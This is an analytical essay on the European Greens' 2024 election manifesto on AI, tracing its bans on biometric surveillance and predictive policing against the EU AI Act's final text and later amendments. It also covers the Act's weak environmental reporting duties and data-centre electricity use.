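# The European Greens' 2024 election manifesto on AI, surveillance and Big Tech

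## What the manifesto is and what it says about AI

*Courage to Change* is the common manifesto of Europe's Green parties for the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Their federation, the European Green Party, adopted it at a congress in Lyon on 4 February 2024. Most of the text concerns climate, the cost of living, democracy and security. In a three-paragraph passage on artificial intelligence, the Greens call for bans on several uses of AI in surveillance and policing, and for a longer list of protections described more loosely. Other passages cover online rights and the digital economy.

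### The party and the parliamentary group

The European Green Party and the Green group in the European Parliament are separate bodies, which matters when asking who has to keep the manifesto's promises. According to the *EGP Statutes*, the European Green Party is a European political party under EU law, open to parties inside and outside the Union that subscribe to its statement of principles, the Green Charter. Under its Rule Book (European Green Party, 2022), the party is responsible for the common election campaign, and its executive, the Committee, proposes to the congress how to prepare a common manifesto.

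Under its statutes, the Greens/EFA group consists of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) elected on lists supported by the European Green Party or by the European Free Alliance, a federation of regionalist parties. The group can also admit other MEPs once they have declared their support for the values in the Charter. An MEP can therefore sit in the group without having endorsed any part of the manifesto.

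The manifesto is a fairly soft political commitment for Green MEPs. The Rule Book gives the group four votes in the party's decisions, but its article on European campaigns does not require MEPs to vote for the manifesto's contents. Euronews (2024), in *Greens congress rubber stamp their manifesto*, called the document the group's manifesto and its roadmap for the next five years in Parliament, which conflates the party with the group. The group set its own priorities for 2024–2029 in July 2024, as Agence Europe reported in *Greens/EFA make 'Green and Social Deal' and fight against far right*. Greens also do not always vote alike. According to the European Green Party's *Draft minutes, 39th EGP Congress, Dublin, 6-8 December 2024* (2024), co-chair Mélanie Vogel acknowledged at the congress that Greens had split over the new European Commission.

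The Greens' promises on AI also have to pass through the EU's law-making process, which no single party controls. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, each work out a position on it. In Parliament, specialised committees draft and amend texts and the full assembly debates and votes on them, as European Alternatives' *EU Parliament Elections 2024 Factsheet 6* (2024) explains. One MEP, the rapporteur, leads work on each law, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in closed talks with the Commission, known as a trilogue, and both must then approve the result.

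The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Negotiators agreed on its contents in December 2023, two months before the Greens voted in Lyon.

### Drafting and adoption

The manifesto took about a year to write. The party's Committee and two working groups, in which member parties took part, drafted it. According to the European Green Party's *EU Election 2024 campaign evaluation report*, over 90 outside organisations were involved, including NGOs, other civil society groups and trade unions, and green businesses also contributed.

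Member parties then had until 17 January 2024 to propose changes. They submitted 54 amendments to the chapter that contains the AI passage, six of them about AI, according to the European Green Party's *Amendments to S 5.3*. The French Greens wrote four of the six. Sweden's Miljöpartiet wrote one on hacking, which it said had risen sharply in Sweden since the arrival of AI and Russia's attack on Ukraine. The last came from Groen, the Flemish Greens, who wanted a principle of human control in the workplace.

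A six-member Amendments Committee chaired a series of sessions to turn competing proposals into compromises. All six AI amendments were still unresolved in the edition of *Amendments to S 5.3* dated 2 February, the day the congress opened. Eight national parties, the Greens/EFA group and the party's Committee had asked to discuss them in person, so delegates settled the final wording in Lyon over the following two days.

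The European Green Party's *Draft Minutes, 7th Extended EGP Congress, Lyon, 2-4 Febr 2024* (2024) record that delegates approved the compromises on the democracy chapter, including those on AI, by 444 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. Delegates voted separately on drugs, federalism, a wealth tax and European security, but not on AI. The minutes show only one speaker raising AI during the presentation of the manifesto. She was a guest, Esther Lynch of the European Trade Union Confederation, who named AI regulation among the unions' priorities.

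The whole manifesto needed two-thirds of the votes cast and received 429 in favour, with 5 against and 10 abstentions. The European Green Party's announcement cited 311 delegates from forty parties and 98.8% in favour. That percentage excludes abstentions; including them, the share is 96.6%. The congress had allocated 456 votes, more than the number of delegates, so some people must have held more than one.

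### The AI passage, demand by demand

The manifesto has three chapters, two of which cover digital policy. The second chapter, on democracy, feminism and human rights, contains the AI passage and a passage on online rights, which covers hate speech, the enforcement of EU platform law, tracking and spyware. The first chapter, on the Green and Social Deal, the European Green Party's programme of climate and social investment, covers the digital economy. There the party calls for shared European data, open technical standards and lower energy use in data processing, but does not mention AI.

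The placement reflects the party's view of AI mainly as a threat to rights that the law has to contain, and much less as an industry that Europe should build. But both chapters criticise state surveillance and tech capitalism. The first describes Europe as "caught between US surveillance capitalism and China-style state control", and the second says AI must not work for "surveillance states or tech capitalism".

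The table lists every demand in the AI passage as the European Green Party published it after adoption, and marks those already in the first draft.

| Demand | Kind | In the first draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans remain in control of AI systems, which must respect human autonomy, dignity and decision-making authority | Principle | No |
| No biometric mass surveillance | Ban | Yes |
| No AI that recognises emotions, gender or sexual orientation | Ban | Yes |
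| No AI-based predictive policing | Ban | Yes |
| Stronger and better enforced non-discrimination and data protection law, so that AI does not discriminate against racialised communities | General aim | Yes |
| More cybersecurity against AI-based hacking, above all for critical infrastructure | General aim | No |
| Transparency in the design and use of AI systems | General aim | No |
| Clear labels on deepfakes and chatbots | Specific rule | No |
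| Environmental provisions, so that AI helps the European Green Deal | General aim | Yes |
| Workers can always disconnect from AI systems | Specific rule | Yes |
| Proper enforcement of copyright law for AI models | General aim | Yes |
| "Data dignity": commercial developers may not take people's data for free | Principle | No |

The three bans are the firmest part of the manifesto's position on AI. The Greens write that these practices "should not be permitted" and attach no exceptions. They introduce the practices with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. All three bans were in the first draft, and none of the six AI amendments concerned them. The member parties do not seem to have disagreed about the bans.

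The manifesto's commitments beyond the bans are softer. The labelling rule and the right to disconnect are specific enough that one could later check whether a law contains them. It would be much harder to tell when the EU had met the demand for "key environmental provisions", because the passage doesn't indicate what they would be. The compromise in Lyon also made some proposals vaguer. The French Greens had wanted the programs that create deepfakes to label them, and had wanted people to have choices about what to do on seeing a label. The adopted sentence keeps the label but doesn't say who must apply it. A French suggestion to prefer "copyleft", a form of licence that keeps works free to share, was withdrawn by its sponsors.

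The law firm Freshfields (2024) described the manifesto's position on AI as strong. That description fits the bans but fits the rest of the passage less well. The passage contains no demands aimed at the most capable general-purpose models, such as testing before release, and it does not propose a regulator or penalties. The Greens mention AI models as such only in relation to copyright.

The opening of the AI passage changed more than the rest before adoption. The European Green Party's *Draft 2024 Manifesto* said that AI had "enormous potential" and could lead to "incredible developments" and "tremendous risks for humanity". The French amendment kept those words and added a wish for people to have more control over the technology. The compromise of 4 February, in the last edition of *Amendments to S 5.3*, replaced them with the statement that AI "harbours key potential" and can create "significant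 challenges for society". The next statement is the principle that humans must remain in control.

The earlier wording contained the stronger warning, and the party removed it. The consolidated chapter prepared for the vote, the European Green Party's *The Courage to Stand Up Against the Far Right*, has lost the strikethrough that marked deleted words. Old and new sentences run together there, so anyone quoting from it could attribute to the adopted manifesto a phrase that delegates had removed.

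The significance of the edit is less clear, because the amendment papers give no reason for it. The delegates toned down the hopes as well as the fears. They changed "enormous" potential to "key" potential and cut "incredible developments", which looks more like a general moderation of the language than a decision that AI is safe. Still, "risks for humanity" was the only phrase in the passage that pointed towards harm on the scale of the whole species, and replacing it with "challenges for society" shifted the emphasis to the nearer harms that the bans address. The edit also added a promise to "implement the principle" of human control, whereas the draft had described a danger without proposing anything that matched it in scale.

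### Digital policy in the campaign

Few voters probably came across the manifesto's AI proposals during the campaign. The message to voters on the front page of the European Green Party's *2024 manifesto* (2024) covers climate, energy bills, the far right and Ukraine, but not AI. Press coverage was similar. Agence Europe obtained the draft before the congress, and its summary, *With an eye on elections, European Green Party is advocating climate justice*, highlighted ecological, social and democratic themes but nothing digital.

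The campaign priorities are better evidence, since the party chose them as the part of the programme people would hear about. The European Green Party published eleven, among them renewable energy, housing, pesticide-free food, animal welfare, taxes on the wealthy and abortion rights. None concerns digital policy. The closest is a remark, under peace and security, that "greater control over vital technologies and supply chains" would make Europe more independent of autocrats. The Committee had based its proposals on commissioned opinion surveys and its own sense of what was politically relevant, and it evidently found too little reason in either to include digital policy.

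The European Greens let the public choose a last priority. The party gathered 5,500 suggestions in December and January and put ten of them to an online vote that ran until 24 April. One of the ten was a ban on algorithms that spread disinformation. This proposal went further than the manifesto's passage on online rights, where the Greens ask the EU to enforce its existing platform law. Voters chose "Clean water for all" in a ballot that drew just over 13,000 votes across the continent.

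The party's documents give different numbers of priorities. The published list has eleven plus the public's choice, and the announcement from Lyon also mentions a twelfth still to come. The evaluation report lists ten plus one. According to the Lyon minutes, the congress amended the list before adopting it, so the Committee may have proposed ten and the delegates added another. Digital policy is not among the priorities in either version.

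In that report, the party also reviewed what it had talked about. About a fifth of its Instagram posts concerned climate, and about a tenth of its social media content concerned the far right. Other frequent subjects were reproductive rights and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The Greens got the most press attention for attacking Russian influence in Parliament and the centre-right's openness to the far right. They do not list AI among their topics, which weakens any claim that voters gave them a mandate on it. In the same report, the party calls the whole manifesto a reference of agreed positions for the years ahead. The AI passage is more useful for that purpose, and Green MEPs are best placed to use it.

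In the June 2024 election, the Greens gained ground in northern, southern and eastern Europe but lost heavily in Germany and France, their strongholds in 2019. The party said their parliamentary group was significantly smaller than after the 2019 election. In October 2024 the group had 52 of Parliament's 720 members. The party counted 44 of these as Greens, of whom 39 came from its member parties and five had joined individually.

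## Biometric surveillance and policing: a full ban or a ban with exceptions

The manifesto proposes three AI bans: on biometric mass surveillance, on AI that recognises emotions, gender or sexual orientation, and on AI-based predictive policing. Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Campaigners use "biometric mass surveillance" to mean untargeted monitoring of people's faces or other bodily traits in public places, but neither the manifesto nor the AI Act defines the term. The Act regulates remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance. It has separate rules for live ("real-time") recognition and for searches of recorded footage ("post").

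The wording of the demand came from the European Parliament. In *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, a Greens/EFA press release of June 2023, Sergey Lagodinsky listed the same practices in almost the same words. Lagodinsky, a German Green and the group's shadow rapporteur on the Act in the civil liberties committee, was welcoming Parliament's vote to include bans on these practices in its negotiating position. The draft manifesto's phrase about risks to humanity, which delegates in Lyon later removed, closely follows a statement in the same press release by Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who was shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee.

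When the Lyon congress met, Parliament's negotiators had already conceded exceptions to several of these bans in the December 2023 deal with the Council, and Parliament's final vote was five weeks away. No member party tried to bring the manifesto into line with the deal. This may have been deliberate, since the Greens/EFA group had promised in *Protecting Privacy*, published early in 2024, to keep opposing biometric surveillance whatever the outcome of the Act. But the close copying suggests that the drafters gave the passage little new thought after the deal.

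### The case for a full ban

Greens argue that people who feel watched are less willing to protest or speak freely. Greens/EFA described this chilling effect as a threat to freedom of assembly and expression, even if the cameras never lead to an arrest. Biometric Update's *Biometric and behavioral mass surveillance* reported that a study the group published made a similar argument about self-censorship. The manifesto separately promises to defend the right to demonstrate and calls for EU race equality law to cover policing.

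The second part of the case is that facial recognition makes errors and discriminates. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who sat in the Greens/EFA group until 2024, was the group's most outspoken opponent of it. In *Historic vote* (2023), he cited false alarm rates as high as 99% and said the technology systematically discriminates against underrepresented groups.

Breyer also argued that exceptions would undo the ban. To find one wanted person, cameras have to scan everyone who walks past. According to Greens/EFA, courts issued European arrest warrants in 2021 alone for more than 6,000 people suspected of the offences covered by the Act's exceptions. Breyer concluded in *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* that police could use these warrants to justify permanent scanning of any public space. However, the Act requires each use to be necessary and limited in time and place, so open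 warrants alone should not be enough to justify permanent scanning. How much the exceptions allow will depend on how strictly national authorities apply those conditions.

The last argument is about function creep, the gradual spread of a tool beyond its original purpose. Breyer warned that governments would treat the list of exceptions as an "instruction manual" for new surveillance laws. The Hungarian law described below is the best early evidence on this prediction.

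### The case for exceptions

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) argued that a full ban would deprive police of a useful tool in emergencies. Its amendments of June 2023 would have allowed live recognition to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects wanted under a European arrest warrant. According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'*, the French EPP member Geoffroy Didier accused other groups in the debate of refusing to use AI to protect children and catch criminals, and of putting ideology before safety. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's original exceptions targeted and balanced.

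Member states wanted exceptions too, and their proposals went further than the EPP's in some respects. Maximilian Henning, who published the Council's proposed wording from the December 2023 negotiations, reports in *The Member States' Wish List* that governments wanted to allow live recognition in investigations of a long list of offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. These included terrorism, murder and rape, but also computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. When the Council announced the deal, it said the changes for law enforcement were needed to preserve the authorities' ability to use AI in their work.

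Neither side offered much evidence on whether live recognition prevents serious crime. Didier and Lenaers relied on the seriousness of the cases. Breyer said that the technology had never prevented a terrorist attack, but did not back this up either. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, made the more practical objection that people who want to hide from the cameras will manage it, and innocent people will suffer. In their manifesto, the Greens propose other ways to fight organised crime, including more exchange of information between European police and intelligence services and an exchange programme for officers.

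### How often live recognition is wrong

Trials by British police provide some of the best public measurements of facial recognition's accuracy. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's test deployments for a 2019 report. The system produced 42 matches, of which the researchers could confirm only eight as correct.

Later software did much better in a more controlled test. In a study published in 2023 by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, about 400 volunteers walked past police cameras among ordinary crowds. At the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. At more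 permissive settings, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people.

These results are consistent with Breyer's 99% because the two sides are measuring different things. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. At the laboratory's rates, police would receive about nine correct alerts and 17 false ones, so roughly two-thirds would be wrong. If only one wanted person passed by, about 95% would be wrong. Because wanted people are rare, a system can misidentify very few people and still produce mostly false alarms.

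The argument for a ban based on error is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, although discrimination remains a risk when police choose a permissive setting. The argument that surveillance chills protest doesn't depend on error, and greater accuracy would strengthen it because the system would be better at tracking the people who attend a demonstration.

### From the Commission's proposal to the deal

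The Commission's April 2021 proposal already banned police from using live recognition in public places, with three exceptions close to those the EPP later supported. Greens/EFA therefore overstated the difference in 2023 when it claimed that none of the bans had been in the Commission's proposal. Parliament had taken a stronger position in an earlier, non-binding report on AI in criminal law, for which Breyer was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* describes that report as backing bans on predictive policing and on police use of biometric data for mass surveillance.

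In committee in May 2023, MEPs rejected the EPP's exceptions for live recognition. The EPP did obtain a compromise that would let police search recorded footage to investigate serious crimes if a court agreed. The EPP then surprised the other parties by tabling its exceptions for live recognition again before the full vote.

Parliament rejected them on 14 June. MEPs backed the full ban on live recognition by 335 votes to 235, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). They then adopted the whole negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. But on the same day they voted down a ban on automated surveillance of behaviour in public, by 306 votes to 277. Parliament therefore entered negotiations with governments asking for less than the manifesto would demand eight months later.

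The final round of the trilogue lasted 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Exemptions for police and security forces were among the hardest points. Henning reported that Dragoș Tudorache, the liberal co-rapporteur, seemed to have supported the Council's demands at least for a time, while his Socialist counterpart, Brando Benifei, opposed them.

According to Greens/EFA, its negotiators pushed for a complete ban on live recognition throughout the trilogue but had to accept exceptions. They first sought a ban on recognition in recorded footage too, then very strict limits, and obtained a rule that police may search only for a particular person and must log and report each use. Both compromises let member states adopt stricter national rules.

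One limit on police searches of recorded footage seems to have disappeared after negotiators announced the deal. The first reports in December indicated that police could search only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* said that this limit had since been dropped, and Greens/EFA confirmed that it was missing from the final text. The Greens lost a restriction that even the EPP had accepted in Parliament.

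### The manifesto and Article 5

Article 5 of the Act contains its bans. The table compares them with the manifesto and with Parliament's position of June 2023.

| Practice | Manifesto | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Ban on biometric mass surveillance | Full ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats and terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
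| Identification from recordings | Same ban, with no separate mention of recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes with court approval | No general ban; high-risk rules and targeted searches only |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Recognising gender | Ban | Ban | No ban |
| Recognising sexual orientation | Ban | Ban | Ban, with a carve-out for categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
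| Predictive policing | Ban | Ban | Ban only on predicting a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits |

The final ban on emotion recognition closely matches the Council's proposed wording. Police may still use AI intended to detect lies, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. Greens/EFA had wanted to ban this use.

Parliament got more of what it wanted on the sorting of people by sensitive traits. The Council had wanted to let authorities infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation whenever the trait was linked to a specific crime. The Act contains no such general exception, but Breyer still thought its exemption for law enforcement would allow racial classification. The Act does not list gender as a protected trait, so it did not meet the manifesto's demand on gender.

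The AI Act's ban on predictive policing is much narrower than the manifesto's. Police may use software to support a human assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Unlike the manifesto's ban, the Act's generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, which can lead police to send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

Parliament's negotiators shortened the Council's list of offences for which police may use live recognition, and the final version omits computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Police also need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and a national law permitting the practice, because the Act does not itself authorise it in any member state. The Act is therefore stricter than critics' talk of legalisation might suggest, but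 it leaves the decision to national governments, which a full ban would not have done.

### The vote of March 2024

On 13 March 2024, Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Greens/EFA members voted 58 to 6 in favour, with no abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both Green negotiators voted yes. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) list the six who voted no:

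- Patrick Breyer, of the German Pirate Party
- Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa, of the Czech Pirate Party
- Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, both elected on the French Green list

In a statement on the day of the vote, Greens/EFA called the Act a historic step. Lagodinsky conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust", but thought the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. He pointed to the bans on monitoring the emotions of students and employees and to the requirement that some users of AI assess its effects on fundamental rights. Van Sparrentak stressed protection from discrimination and new requirements for the largest AI models.

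The Pirates thought the concessions were too large. In the European Pirate Party's *Pirates* (2024), Breyer said that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance but had ended up legitimising it. He named Hungary's government as one that might take advantage of this. Kolaja welcomed parts of the Act, including rules he had negotiated on software that monitors students during online exams, but concluded that the negatives outweighed the positives.

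Civil society groups were also disappointed. Reclaim Your Face argued in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that most biometric mass surveillance practices would remain legal. In *EU* (2024), the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed many of the Act's bans but regretted that it did not completely ban some of the most harmful uses of biometrics.

The Pirates belonged to a different European party, so the Greens' manifesto did not bind them, even politically. Yet they stayed closer to it on biometric surveillance than almost all the Green MEPs did. The Greens had a reasonable defence because MEPs were voting on the whole Act. Rejecting it would have removed the new limits on police along with the exceptions, leaving facial recognition subject to data protection and fundamental rights law but not to the Act's additional bans. The Pirates could also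 vote no with little consequence, since the Act was certain to pass.

### Guidelines and the Hungarian test

The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how to interpret them, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines confirm that forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban on predictive policing. They also confirm that police cannot avoid the stricter rules for live identification by waiting a few moments and then searching the recording. The delay must be significant, which it is at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

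That line soon mattered in Hungary, where parliament passed a law aimed at Pride marches in March 2025. It allowed the authorities to ban events that they considered in breach of the country's "child protection" rules, which restrict the depiction of homosexuality. Anyone attending a banned event risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them.

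Attending a banned march is a petty offence, much less serious than the crimes for which the Act allows live recognition. If Hungarian police ran the searches during a march, they would probably breach Article 5. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system could work quickly enough to count as live. If police searched the footage days later, the ban would not apply. They would still have to comply with data protection and fundamental rights law, but the AI Act's safeguards for recorded footage were not yet in force. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have banned these later searches too, because it allowed such searches only for serious crimes.

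Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, a Green, declared the June 2025 march a municipal event to get around the police ban. More than 100,000 people came by most estimates, and police later announced that they would not fine participants. The turnout is some evidence against the claim that facial recognition keeps people away from protests. But the march had become a demonstration against the government and had the city's backing, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave at a smaller event. The Hungarian case supports the Greens more clearly on function creep, because a government had turned facial recognition against peaceful demonstrators within months of the AI Act's bans taking effect.

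### The Digital Omnibus

The Greens next had to defend the Act against delay. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. It also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. Van Sparrentak negotiated for the group again, this time alongside Gregorová, who had voted against the Act in 2024.

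Talks on the AI Omnibus broke down in April 2026 after twelve hours. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), van Sparrentak accused the EPP of risking legal chaos to benefit technology lobbyists and a few German companies. Gregorová said that the group had come to close a deal on nudification apps and that the EPP had put exemptions for industry first, but neither she nor van Sparrentak mentioned facial recognition.

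Negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the Greens thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but welcomed the new ban. The group split more than it had in 2024. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 35 Greens/EFA members in favour, or 76% of those who voted. The other 11 voted against or abstained.

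The delay also postpones the limits on searches of recorded footage that Green negotiators accepted in place of a ban, including the rule that police may search only for a particular person. These searches fall into the category of stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, duties for such systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

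## The energy and environmental footprint of AI

The European Green Party makes only one environmental demand in its manifesto's passage on AI, a vague call for provisions that make AI help the Green Deal, the EU's programme for climate neutrality by 2050. In the economic chapter, which is slightly more concrete, the party promises laws to "cut the energy consumption linked to data processing and cryptocurrency" and to increase the reuse and recycling of digital devices, but it sets no target or date.

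Neither passage asks developers to measure or report the energy, water or materials that AI uses. The closest pledge is that consumers should get clear information about the environmental footprint of products and services sold in the EU. The drafters were probably thinking of physical goods, since the same sentence mentions product lifespan, though the wording could also cover a chatbot. The omission is odd because Green MEPs had asked for this kind of reporting two years earlier, during work on the AI Act.

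### What Green MEPs proposed

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left AI's environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct. In January 2022, Greens on Parliament's environment committee tried to add binding rules as the committee prepared its opinion on the Act. The European Parliament's *Amendments 68* (2022) include proposals from two French Greens, Marie Toussaint and David Cormand, and from Margrete Auken, a Danish MEP acting for the Greens/EFA group. Both sets of proposals would have required developers to report training time, resource use and the energy a system would need over its lifetime, and to send carbon emission reports to regulators.

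Auken's proposals went well beyond reporting, as Parltrack's *68 Amendments of Margrete AUKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to assess each system's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal. A proposed annex listed what to measure, including computing power, the location of the hardware, and heat and electronic waste.

She also wanted a heavy environmental impact to be enough on its own to make a system high-risk. One test was whether a system needed retraining more often than 60% of comparable systems. This was a poor test because it ranked systems against each other, so some would always fail it, however little electricity they used.

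Toussaint and Cormand also proposed the most radical idea, a "proportionality framework". It would have let the authorities stop a model's training if the expected environmental harm outweighed the benefits, or if a solution without AI worked equally well. Someone would have had to estimate the model's benefits before it existed, which might be possible for a system with one purpose but would be very hard for a general-purpose model.

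The European Parliament's June 2023 position on the AI Act included requirements to measure environmental impact but no power to stop training. Providers would have had to design high-risk systems that could record their energy consumption, resource use and environmental impact throughout their life cycle. Providers of foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, would have had a similar duty. They would also have had to apply standards for reducing energy use and waste once such standards existed. Socialists on the environment committee had also tabled environmental amendments, so the Greens don't deserve sole credit for these provisions.

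Neither duty required companies to publish what they recorded. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had called for public reporting of the resource use and emissions of all AI systems, whatever their level of risk.

### What survived in the Act

Negotiators removed most of Parliament's environmental rules in the trilogue.

| Subject | Greens/EFA, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
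|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Carbon reports to regulators | Built-in measurement of energy and resource use | An energy figure in the technical documentation |
| High-risk systems | Full life-cycle assessment | Built-in recording of energy, resources and environmental impact | No duty to record; the Commission must request standards |
| Environmental harm as a reason to classify a use as high-risk | Yes | Yes, through later additions to the list | No |
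| Power to stop wasteful training | Yes | No | No |

Only the first of the four remaining provisions requires a company to produce a figure. Providers of general-purpose models must include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in their technical documentation. Those that do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. Providers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they fall into the Act's systemic-risk category, which covers the most capable models. Neither the public nor businesses that build products on the model have a right to see the figure.

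*The EU AI Act and environmental protection* (2024), a commentary from the German Greens' political foundation, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, points out that this rule does not cover water, minerals or electronic waste. In its interpretation, the rule also covers only training, which would leave out the electricity a model uses once millions of people have access to it.

The second provision, on technical standards, requires the Commission to ask European standards bodies for documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, and on developing general-purpose models efficiently. Companies can choose whether to follow the resulting standards. Doing so normally helps a company show that it complies with the law, but the Act sets no minimum energy efficiency, so the incentive here is weak. Progress also seems slow. According to SDIA, an alliance for sustainable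 digital infrastructure, the Commission sent its standards request in May 2023, months before negotiators finished the Act. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Energy and resource efficiency* that nobody has yet defined the detailed documentation requirements.

The third provision encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may include commitments on energy-efficient programming and training. These codes should have clear objectives and indicators.

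Finally, by August 2028 and every four years after that, the Commission must publish a report on progress with the standards for general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are needed. Auken had wanted a review every two years, accompanied by a proposal to regulate energy efficiency.

*AI, Climate, and Regulation*, a scholarly paper from 2024, gives one of the more favourable assessments of the Act's climate provisions, describing them as substantial. That seems generous, since the only figure the Act requires goes into a confidential file.

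### Measuring first and regulating later

The main argument for starting with measurement is that AI systems differ enormously in efficiency. *The European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act* (Gailhofer, Führ and Gröger, 2023) cites research suggesting that the choice of model, data centre and processor can cut the carbon footprint by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If this is even roughly right, customers could save a lot of energy by choosing well, but they need comparable figures to choose from. Regulators need them too, since a limit set without data could be meaningless or impossible to meet.

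Local communities also have an interest in disclosure. In Cerrillos, Chile, residents had to go to court for information about a planned Google data centre, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The project would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day in an area suffering from drought.

One objection to energy reporting is the cost to developers. Gailhofer and colleagues think it would be modest, because large cloud providers already give customers energy data and software can estimate consumption while programmers work. They suggest exempting small applications, such as those that draw less than 10 kilowatts. Secrecy is a harder problem, because energy figures can reveal how much computing power a company put into a model, which its competitors would like to know. This is a reason to report some details only to regulators, but not to withhold every figure from the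 public.

Critics can also say that the methods are unreliable, since results depend on the hardware, the source of electricity and where the calculation begins and ends. Gailhofer and colleagues reply that an existing life-cycle method for cloud services would work for AI. Gröger helped to develop that method, so their assessment is not neutral. But they also point to the open-source model BLOOM, whose developers published its energy use, which shows that a willing company can measure this. It is harder to get different companies to measure the same things, and a common standard would serve that purpose.

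The last objection is that AI may save more emissions elsewhere than it causes. Socialists on the environment committee argued that it could balance electricity grids and reduce resource use. Centre-right members pointed to its use with data from Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. The Greens largely agreed, and Auken's amendments mentioned reducing pesticides and restoring biodiversity. However, AI can increase consumption. Gailhofer and colleagues give the example of driverless cars that circle the block while their owners shop, because they no longer need to park.

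Possible energy savings are a good argument against capping AI's energy use or stopping training runs, but not against reporting that use, because anyone who claims that AI saves energy overall has to know how much it uses.

### How much electricity is at stake

Data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or 1.5% of the world total, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Their use is projected to reach 945 TWh by 2030. These figures match the International Energy Agency's 2025 estimates and cover all data centres, including those that mainly store files or stream video.

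Figures for the EU are less consistent. Citing the European Environment Agency, the European Greens' December 2025 resolution *European Digital Democracy* said data centres used about 3% of the EU's electricity and could use 10% by 2030. But The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) put the 2030 share at just over 3%. That is close to the 3.21% forecast for 2030 in the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which put the 2018 share at 2.7%.

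The lower forecast is probably out of date because it largely predates the boom in generative AI. The higher one looks too high for 2030. If European data centres grew as fast as the global projection and other demand stayed level, their share would rise from 3% to 6–7%. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity by the early 2030s, which would bring the share to 8–9% if consumption also tripled.

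A single question to a chatbot uses very little. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. Suppose a service answers one billion such prompts a day:

- 0.24 watt-hours × 1 billion = 240 megawatt-hours a day
- 240 megawatt-hours × 365 = 87,600 megawatt-hours, or about 0.09 TWh, a year

This is about 0.02% of what the world's data centres use. However, Google's figure includes cooling and idle machines but excludes training, the user's device and the internet connection. It applies to text, whereas video generation and long tasks by AI agents can use far more energy. It is also a median, and a yearly total has to be calculated from the average. If a few demanding requests made the average ten times the median, the total would be nearly 0.9 TWh. Google chose what to count and publish, and the AI Act gives outsiders no way to check the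 figure.

### Data-centre rules in 2025 and 2026

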